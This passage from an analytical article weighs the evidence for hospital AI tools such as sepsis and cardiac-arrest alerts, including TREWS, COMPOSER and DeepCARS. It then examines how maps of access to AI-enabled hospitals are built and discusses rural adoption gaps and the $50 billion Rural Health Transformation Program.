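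Timing is another problem. The odds of death in the program wards fell by an average of 11% a year (confidence interval 4% to 17%), but that average covers the period from 2020, and the first ward joined in November 2021. A decline that began before the program would therefore make the program look more effective. HERACLES also missed eight of 11 confirmed sepsis cases in a test on an isolation ward that takes patients with blood cancers.

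The Korean tool, DeepCARS, uses four routine vital signs to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. When the risk score reaches 90, the health record displays an alert to the bedside nurse and the responsible doctor. Staff were trained to interpret the scores, but no rule required them to respond, and none of the hospitals had a rapid response team.

Kim and colleagues compared 70,933 admissions before the tool's introduction with 93,828 later admissions at the same hospitals. In-hospital mortality was 1.26% without the tool and 1.05% with it. After adjustment, mortality was 15% lower with the tool (confidence interval 10% to 21%). Among sepsis patients, mortality was 9.8% without the tool and 6.7% with it. The adjusted rate was 22% lower with the tool (13% to 31%).

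Part of the sepsis result may come from a change in who counted as a sepsis patient. The share of admissions with sepsis rose from 4.3% to 5.6%. The unadjusted death rate among sepsis patients fell by 32%, but sepsis deaths per 1,000 admissions of any kind fell by 12%, from 4.2 to 3.7. The 32% exaggerates the improvement if the hospitals were identifying more mild cases, while the 12% understates it if more patients really had sepsis.

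The staggered start did less than it could have to separate the tool's effect from changes over time, because hospitals with and without the tool overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024 and the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. Almost all of one hospital's time with the tool also coincided with a national disruption to Korean health care in 2024. When the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and year, mortality was still lower with the tool, which is the study's best evidence against a simple time trend.

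The number of alerts is another reason for caution. The adjusted result implies about 170 fewer deaths than expected, but only 1,240 admissions in the later period triggered an alert. If the alerts alone prevented those deaths, they saved about one in seven of the patients they flagged. Staff could also see scores too low to trigger an alert and may have acted on them. But the time from alert to stronger antibiotics did not shorten significantly, so it is unclear how the tool would have saved lives. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

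The result closest to the September pneumonia finding comes from the Korean lung departments, where mortality, after adjustment, was 38% lower than in the earlier period. But that earlier period began in January 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, whose decline could account for some of the difference.

### TREWS, COMPOSER and what followed

Several years earlier, researchers had reported fewer sepsis deaths with AI alerts. The best-known example is TREWS, which Suchi Saria and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University began developing in 2015. According to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, it scans health records for signs of sepsis and adds a note to the patient's chart listing the reasons for concern. A doctor or nurse then reviews the patient and decides whether to treat. Saria also founded Bayesian Health, which developed TREWS further.

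Every patient in the comparison behind the headline result had the tool, so the result should be interpreted cautiously. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, explain that the researchers compared patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts were not confirmed in that time. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. But staff may respond faster when sepsis is obvious or the shift is well staffed, and both could affect survival. Taj and colleagues judged the study at serious risk of bias.

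COMPOSER, a later system, alerts a nurse in the emergency department, who can then notify a doctor. Among 6,217 sepsis patients in two departments, mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than a model predicted using data from before the tool was introduced (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Completion of the sepsis care bundle was 5.0 points higher. Antibiotics came sooner only when the nurse answered the alert that they would notify a doctor immediately, which suggests that the tool worked through that response. The study had no concurrent control group, so another change at the same time could also have improved survival.

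The San Diego feedback raised SEP-1 scores more than twice as much as COMPOSER did, but deaths did not detectably fall. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but their results fit the earlier evidence that a higher score is a poor measure of lives saved.

Randomized trials of sepsis alerts have since found faster treatment. Taj and colleagues describe a US trial of 598 patients in which software flagged possible sepsis and messaged a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5. In a Thai trial of 574 patients, an alert on a shared screen raised the proportion who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Neither trial was large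 enough to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint about a sepsis model from Epic, reports a much larger benefit. Inpatient mortality was 1.21% during the four months after one health system made the model visible to clinicians, compared with the 1.82% the researchers had predicted without it. Across 14,254 hospital encounters, that is about 87 fewer deaths than the 259 expected. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, which would be 86 of the 259. To account for the difference, the model would have had to prevent practically every death involving sepsis, so the predicted mortality was probably too high.

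The strongest evidence on survival comes from two randomized trials of other kinds of warning. The first, described in NEJM Clinician, covered about 60,000 admissions in 74 hospital units and tested an early warning system that analyzed nurses' entries in patients' records in real time. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The second trial, in Taiwan, covered 15,965 patients. An AI model analyzed their electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned the doctor if a patient had a high risk of death. Mortality within 90 days was 3.6% with the warnings and 4.3% without them, according to Taj and colleagues, with most of the benefit among patients the model classified as high-risk.

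### Tools that did not help

The review by Taj and colleagues also includes disappointing results. They searched for studies of AI that advised clinicians during real care and found nine, six of them randomized. One of the six, which used standardized cases instead of live patients, gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference had a confidence interval from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this null result is weak evidence about what current models could do.

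Another trial, also in Taiwan, used AI to find weak hearts from electrocardiograms in 13,631 hospital patients. Doctors diagnosed more cases with the tool, but 30-day mortality was about the same. Taj and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers changed the definition of their main outcome.

Kim and colleagues cite a randomized trial of a commercial system that displayed each patient's changing risk without requiring a response. They suggest that the system may have failed to improve patient outcomes because of weak predictions, the pandemic or the way hospitals introduced it. DeepCARS also left the response to staff, so its favorable before-and-after results are harder to accept without a randomized trial.

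Some tools make poor predictions to begin with. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an independent test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis.

Unpublished failures could make these tools look better than they are. A hospital that switches off a bad alert may never report it, and Taj and colleagues did not search trial registries or preprints. Many researchers also test only the predictions. Of 11 studies covered in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured what happened when clinicians used the alerts. None of the nine studies that Taj and colleagues found had planned to measure harms, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

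### Would these tools count as workflow AI?

The uses named in the AHA surveys allow a provisional comparison.

| Tool | What the AI produces | What staff do next | Closest survey use | Workflow AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego chart review | A SEP-1 verdict at discharge | Specialists check it and send the physician feedback | Automating routine tasks | Possibly |
| New Jersey deterioration index | A risk score every 15 minutes | A rapid response team assesses the patient | Predictive analytics | Probably not |
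| HERACLES in Lausanne | Sepsis labels for completed stays | Wards and the sepsis team review their performance | Operational efficiency, at a stretch | Unclear |
| DeepCARS in Korea | A 24-hour risk of cardiac arrest | A nurse or doctor may reassess the patient | Predictive analytics | Probably not |
| TREWS | A sepsis warning with reasons | A doctor or nurse reviews the patient | Decision support | Probably not |
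| COMPOSER | A sepsis warning | A nurse notifies a doctor | Decision support | Probably not |

The San Diego tool is the best candidate because reviewing charts for CMS is routine administrative work, and a hospital that used it could reasonably report having automated a routine task. But the researchers did not test whether the time saved improved care. SEP-1 scores rose after physicians learned what they had missed, and a hospital that automated its billing or supply orders would not get that benefit.

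Some clinical tools also change the order of work. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that when AI moved urgent cases up the list of scans awaiting review, the time to detect blood clots in the lungs fell from 7,714 minutes (more than five days) to 87. Here, better workflow led to faster diagnosis, but the AI first had to identify likely clots, which scheduling software does not do.

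### From a sepsis alert to scheduling software

A sepsis alert identifies a patient who may need treatment within hours, and it can affect that patient's care almost immediately if a nurse or doctor responds. Scheduling software affects patients much less directly. It forecasts how many nurses a ward will need, but a manager must then approve the roster and enough nurses must be available. Patients benefit only if the extra staff notice a problem or deliver treatment sooner.

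Cimiotti and colleagues found that each extra daily hour of nursing was associated with about six fewer deaths per 1,000 sepsis patients. If this link is causal, a scheduling tool that added ten minutes of nursing per patient per day would prevent about one death per 1,000. The tool would have to add about three hours to match the 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 reported for COMPOSER. Scheduling software mostly moves existing nursing hours around, so a large gain on one ward could leave another short-staffed.

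Evidence that alerts work could weaken the case for scheduling software, because hospitals with the software may also be more likely to have effective alerts. If 60% of hospitals with scheduling software had such an alert, compared with 20% of other hospitals, and it raised bundle completion by five percentage points, as COMPOSER reportedly did, average completion would be two points higher (0.40 × 5) at hospitals with scheduling software even if the software had no effect.

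Alerts and scheduling software might also work better together. An alert does little good if nobody is free to respond, and better scheduling could make a nurse or a response team available. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning scheduling software to some wards in hospitals that already use the same alert. They would need to measure unfilled shifts, nursing hours and the time from alert to antibiotics, as well as deaths. If mortality fell but none of the other measures improved, better scheduling would be an unlikely explanation.

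## Who lives far from an AI-enabled hospital?

About 114.6 million people, roughly a third of the US population, live more than 30 minutes from an AI-enabled hospital, according to the September analysis. Many of them probably live near a hospital that the researchers did not count as having AI, so the total depends heavily on how they defined "AI-enabled" and on which hospitals answered the survey. Rural hospitals use less AI than urban ones, but this harms patients only if the tools work.

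### How researchers count people who live too far away

The exact method behind the 114.6 million is unconfirmed, but researchers usually make this kind of calculation in four steps:

1. They divide the country into small areas, such as ZIP codes or census tracts, and treat everyone in an area as living at its center.
2. They use mapping software to estimate the driving time from each center to each hospital.
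3. They remove every hospital that does not meet their definition of AI-enabled.
4. They find the shortest remaining drive for each area. If it is over 30 minutes, they add everyone in the area to the total.

*Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries After Cancer Surgery in Hospitals That Subsequently Closed* used the first two steps for a different purpose. Its researchers calculated driving times from the center of each patient's ZIP code to every hospital that did the surgery.

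An invented region of 100,000 people shows how the total comes about:

| Place | People | Drive to nearest hospital | Drive to nearest AI-enabled hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60,000 | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Suburb | 25,000 | 15 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Town | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Farmland | 5,000 | 50 minutes | 75 minutes |

Here 15,000 people live more than 30 minutes from an AI-enabled hospital. Of these, 10,000 live within 30 minutes of the town's hospital, but it has no AI. The other 5,000 live in the farmland and have no hospital of any kind within 30 minutes. If the town's hospital installed AI, the total would fall to 5,000. The farmland residents' drive to an AI-enabled hospital would fall from 75 minutes to 50, still above the 30-minute cutoff.

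The first two steps introduce some error, because a family may live many miles from the center of a large rural ZIP code and mapping software usually assumes that everyone has a car. Which hospitals are counted probably matters more. Unless the researchers removed psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals before measuring access, a person could count as living near an AI-enabled hospital that doesn't treat illnesses such as pneumonia. Including those hospitals would make the estimate of 114.6 million too low, while counting unanswered questions as "no AI" would make it too high.

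The population total that the researchers divided by is also unconfirmed. The share would be 35% with the 2020 census total of 331 million and 34% with a more recent total.

### Distance from AI and distance from any hospital

Johnson estimated that about 71% of Americans live within 30 minutes of an AI-enabled hospital, which leaves about 29% farther away. The September share is higher, and a different population total can't explain the difference, because 114.6 million people would be 29% of the population only if the country had about 395 million residents.

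He also found that the worst-served tenth of people travel about 61 miles to reach an AI-enabled hospital, compared with about 11 miles to reach any hospital. At an average of 50 miles an hour, those trips would take 73 and 13 minutes. If both figures describe the same people, most of them have a hospital fairly close by but must travel about 50 miles farther to reach one that counts as AI-enabled. The figures could instead describe two groups, the tenth who live farthest from an AI-enabled hospital and the tenth who live farthest from any hospital. In both cases, a lack of reported AI adds much more distance than a lack of hospitals.

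Johnson's figure for robotics also supports this. About 84% of people live within 30 minutes of a hospital with robotics, so at least 84% live that close to some hospital. Since 71% live that close to an AI-enabled hospital, at least 13% of the population, or about 44 million people, have a hospital within 30 minutes but not an AI-enabled one. They make up at least 45% of the people Johnson counted as far from an AI-enabled hospital. The true share is probably higher, because many hospitals have no robot.

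The same breakdown is unconfirmed for the September analysis. It would help a government decide what to do, because installing software could bring AI to people whose local hospital lacks it but would not solve the more basic problem of having no local hospital.

### Where the gaps are, and whether they persisted

The regional pattern in the September analysis is also unconfirmed, and other studies give only a rough idea of what it might be. Liu compared each county's average clinical AI score with those of neighboring counties. Low-scoring counties clustered in parts of the South, Appalachia and the Great Plains, while high-scoring counties clustered mainly in metropolitan areas of the Northeast and parts of the West Coast. Liu scored hospitals zero if they left all the AI questions blank, so the map partly shows where hospitals didn't answer.

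The study of Epic customers, which did not rely on survey answers, found a different pattern for AI that drafts clinical notes, with lower adoption in the Midwest than in the South, according to Emory University. The studies may disagree because they cover different tools and hospitals. A region that is behind on one kind of AI may not be behind on workflow AI.

Researchers would need comparable data from at least two years to show that gaps in access persisted, but AHA surveys are difficult to compare across years. In the 2024 IT Supplement, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their health records. In the 2025 edition, the share was 57%, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. The drop more likely reflects changes in the questions or in which hospitals answered, since hospitals are unlikely to have removed that much software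 in a year. An access map based on these two surveys would show millions of people losing AI that their hospitals probably still had.

Adoption itself also grew quickly. Over the same period, the share of hospitals with generative AI in their health records rose from 31.5% to 61%, so a map based on answers from 2024 would soon have been out of date. It is unconfirmed whether the September researchers compared several years, or whether they used the same definition of AI in each.

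### Rural, critical access and independent hospitals

In 2024, 56% of rural hospitals and 81% of urban hospitals had predictive AI in their health records, according to the American Hospital Association. The share was 50% among critical access hospitals, which are small, usually remote hospitals with a special federal payment status, and 80% among other hospitals. Both gaps were smaller than the 49-percentage-point gap between hospitals in health systems and independent hospitals that year. ASTP/ONC found that hospitals most often used predictive AI to forecast inpatients' risks, so these rates are a poor guide to the use of AI for staff scheduling and other workflow tasks.

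Critical access hospitals strongly affect any access map. The American Hospital Association describes them as at least 35 miles from the next hospital, although some are closer because they qualified under older exceptions. Few people can drive 35 miles in 30 minutes, so if such a hospital doesn't count as AI-enabled, nearly everyone in its town will count as living too far from one that does.

By 2025, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, inside or outside the health record. Generative AI was in use at 77% and predictive AI at 69%. The researchers estimated how adoption differed between types of hospital when other characteristics were the same:

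| Comparison, in percentage points | Predictive AI | Generative AI | Any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a system, compared with independent | +24.4 | +16.3 | +12.7 |
| Uses Epic, compared with another vendor | +21.0 | +20.2 | +16.8 |
| Top fifth for operating margin, compared with the rest | +12.9 | +10.6 | +10.6 |
| Critical access, compared with other hospitals | −8.2 | −3.1* | −4.9 |
| In the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with the rest | −6.0 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
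| Urban, compared with rural | −0.2* | −1.8* | −0.3* |

*Not statistically significant.

After adjustment, the difference between urban and rural hospitals almost disappears. A rural hospital that belongs to a system, uses Epic and has a healthy margin is about as likely to have AI as a similar urban hospital. Rural patients still don't necessarily have equal access, because rural hospitals are more often small and the adjusted comparison removes differences in size. The unadjusted rates are better for describing access, while the adjusted differences help to show what a rural hospital might need to catch up.

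The size of the rural gap also depends on the definition of adoption. In Liu's 2024 data, 45% of rural hospitals and 44% of urban ones had a clinical AI score above zero, so by his loosest definition there was no rural gap. But only 9% of rural hospitals were in his high tier, compared with 22% of urban hospitals. Rural hospitals may have tried AI about as often as urban ones but used it less widely. His low tier may also include hospitals that answered the survey but had no AI, in which case the 45% is too high.

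Generative AI may be spreading more evenly than predictive AI. Critical access hospitals were significantly behind in predictive AI in 2025 but not in generative AI, though the two estimates are close enough that the difference between them could be chance. The researchers suggest that hospitals see generative tools such as note-drafting software as less risky, and that these tools depend less on well-organized patient data.

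### Why a hospital might not adopt AI

National data show which hospitals lack AI, but much less about why. For the 2025 figures, the AHA asked hospitals whether they used each type of AI, planned to add it within a year, had no such plans or didn't know, but it did not ask for their reasons. The usual explanations therefore come from researchers who compared adopters with other hospitals, and rural hospitals' own reasons are unconfirmed.

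Cost is one possible explanation, because much of the work of introducing a tool is the same at a small hospital as at a large one. Each hospital has to review the contract, connect the software to patient records, train staff and check that the tool works. If this work and the license cost $200,000 a year, a hospital with 20,000 annual admissions would pay $10 per admission, while one with 500 would pay $400. Vendors often charge small hospitals less, but the discount would have to be very large to close that gap.

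Hospitals in a system share these costs and have access to technical staff. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2025, those in systems were 43 percentage points more likely to use models they had developed themselves, though many of these models were probably adapted from commercial products. An independent hospital with two people in its technology department is unlikely to develop or adapt a model.

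A hospital's choice of health record system matters almost as much as whether it belongs to a hospital system. A hospital that uses Epic can often switch on a tool Epic has already built, while one with another vendor may have to buy a separate product and connect it. Replacing a record system to get better AI would rarely make sense for a small hospital.

Liu points to broader shortages in rural areas, including broadband, staff and help putting tools into use. In his model, a high volume of video visits raised the predicted adoption of clinical AI less for rural hospitals than for metropolitan ones. If video visits indicate digital capacity, rural hospitals may need more than good equipment to adopt AI. Liu cautions that his data don't identify the cause.

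Some hospitals may have good reasons to wait. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that in 2024, 54% of small hospitals had no generative AI in their health records and no plan to add it within a year, compared with 25% of large hospitals. Scheduling software can improve little at a hospital with three nurses on a shift, because the manager can see the whole roster at a glance. An access map would show that hospital's decision to wait as a gap, even if the software would have been useless there.

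### How far unanswered surveys inflate the gap

Treating unanswered survey questions as "no AI" distorts an access map most in places with only one hospital. Suppose 60% of hospitals have workflow AI and half of all hospitals answer the survey. If hospitals with and without AI are equally likely to answer, researchers would find AI at only 30% of hospitals. Among towns with one hospital and no other within 30 minutes, 40% really have no AI nearby, but the researchers would report 70%.

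In a city, one hospital recognized as using AI is enough to put everyone within range. If ten hospitals are within 30 minutes and each has a 30% chance of being recognized, the chance that researchers miss all of them is about 3%. The same response rate that causes a 30-point error in one-hospital towns causes only a 3-point error in large cities. Rural areas would therefore appear much further behind than they are, even if rural hospitals answered the survey as often as urban ones.

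Researchers could set limits on this error by calculating the total twice, counting every blank first as a no and then as a yes. If the first calculation gave 115 million people and the second 100 million, non-response would have little effect, but if the second gave 40 million, the headline figure would mostly reflect missing answers.

### What living near an AI-enabled hospital is worth

Even an accurate map would be a quite indirect measure of a patient's care. A hospital can count as AI-enabled because of software in its billing department. Some people also bypass their nearest hospital because of their insurance, an ambulance crew's decision or a doctor's referral. The cancer surgery researchers identified which patients had used their nearest hospital, but a count of people living within 30 minutes of a hospital doesn't measure where they would go for care.

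Distance also matters differently for workflow AI than for surgical robots. A patient who needs a planned operation can choose to travel to a hospital with a robot, but patients don't travel to a hospital for its staffing software. For a patient with suspected sepsis, driving 50 miles past the local hospital would be dangerous because it would delay antibiotics by about an hour. What matters to that patient is the quality of the local hospital, and AI accounts for at most a small part of that quality.

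Patients can benefit from some AI without traveling. *3 ways rural hospitals are using AI to boost access*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that more than 12,000 patients used mental health services for the first time through a virtual care program at Sanford Health, a large health system based in South Dakota. AI supports the program with documentation and remote workflows. A patient who lives two hours from the nearest Sanford hospital could benefit from the program but would count as having no access on a 30-minute travel map.

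Distance from an AI-enabled hospital matters only if AI improves care. The direct tests found benefits mainly for alerts and other clinical tools, and none tested scheduling software. If the tools do work, unequal adoption is a serious concern. Ilana Graetz of Emory University, one of the researchers on the Epic study, warns that unequal access to note-drafting AI could widen existing differences between well-resourced and under-resourced hospitals.

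Uneven adoption of an effective tool could substantially widen the gap in deaths between rural and urban patients. Suppose a tool prevents ten deaths per 1,000 sepsis patients wherever hospitals use it, and that 80% of urban hospitals and 50% of rural hospitals have it. Deaths would fall by an average of eight per 1,000 in urban hospitals and five per 1,000 in rural ones. Both groups would be better off, but the gap between them would grow by three deaths per 1,000. If the tool had no effect on deaths, uneven adoption would not change the gap.

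Unequal adoption could also widen financial gaps between hospitals, even if care doesn't change. By 2025, 53% of hospitals used AI to simplify or automate billing, and 45% used it to generate or suggest billing codes. If these tools bring in more revenue, the hospitals that have them can afford more nurses, and hospitals that were already struggling will fall further behind. An access map that included billing tools would be a poor measure of clinical care but could still show this financial gap.

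### The $50 billion rural program

The federal government is now paying for AI in rural areas through the Rural Health Transformation Program. Congress created the program in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 and gave it $50 billion over five years. States apply for the money and propose how to spend it. They can use it for training and technical help for hospitals adopting technology such as AI, robotics and remote monitoring, but also for many other things, including recruiting health workers. The amount that will go to AI, and to workflow tools in particular, is unconfirmed.

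Supporters can make a good case that the program addresses the right obstacle, the high cost per patient at small hospitals. A state could negotiate one contract for all these hospitals, giving independent ones some of the advantages of a system. The researchers who analyzed the 2025 survey suggest that the program may help critical access and other rural hospitals build their capacity to use AI, if the tools prove valuable.

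Rural health systems also report encouraging results. According to Becker's Hospital Review, automated outreach at Sanford Health raised the share of successful contacts about appointments from 40% to 56%. The article also describes doctors who did less charting after hours with an AI tool, some of whom said they would consider leaving if they lost it. Keeping doctors is especially valuable in a town with only two or three. But these are early reports without comparison groups, and more successful contacts don't necessarily mean better health. Sanford is also much larger than the independent hospitals that have the most trouble adopting AI.

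The main argument against the spending is the lack of evidence. Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that the program is set to bring many AI tools to rural areas despite little evidence that they improve access or health there. Results from large hospitals may not apply to rural ones, since a hospital with a single doctor on duty at night has no rapid response team to answer an alert.

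Rural hospitals may also need the money for something more urgent. In June 2025, AHA News' *Rural hospitals at risk due to cuts in OBBBA* (2025) described an analysis by the Sheps Center at the University of North Carolina. It found that the health care cuts in a draft of the law could put more than 300 rural hospitals at risk of closing, converting to another type of facility or reducing services. As passed, the law funds AI for rural hospitals but also cuts other health spending they depend on. When a town's only hospital closes, residents lose emergency care as well as any AI the hospital had.

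A hospital could also spend the money on nurses. Suppose a workflow tool costs a small hospital $120,000 a year, roughly the cost of one nurse. If the hospital has ten inpatients on an average day, a full-time nurse who works 1,800 hours a year would give each of them about 30 more minutes of care a day. If the link between nursing hours and survival is causal, that would mean about three fewer deaths per 1,000 sepsis patients, based on figures from Cimiotti and colleagues. No comparable estimate exists for scheduling software. The comparison assumes that the hospital can find a nurse to hire. Many rural hospitals can't, which is one of the better arguments for trying software instead.

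Hospitals also have to plan for the end of the funding, because most AI tools are subscriptions. A hospital that starts using one with program money will eventually have to pay for it from its own budget or stop using it.
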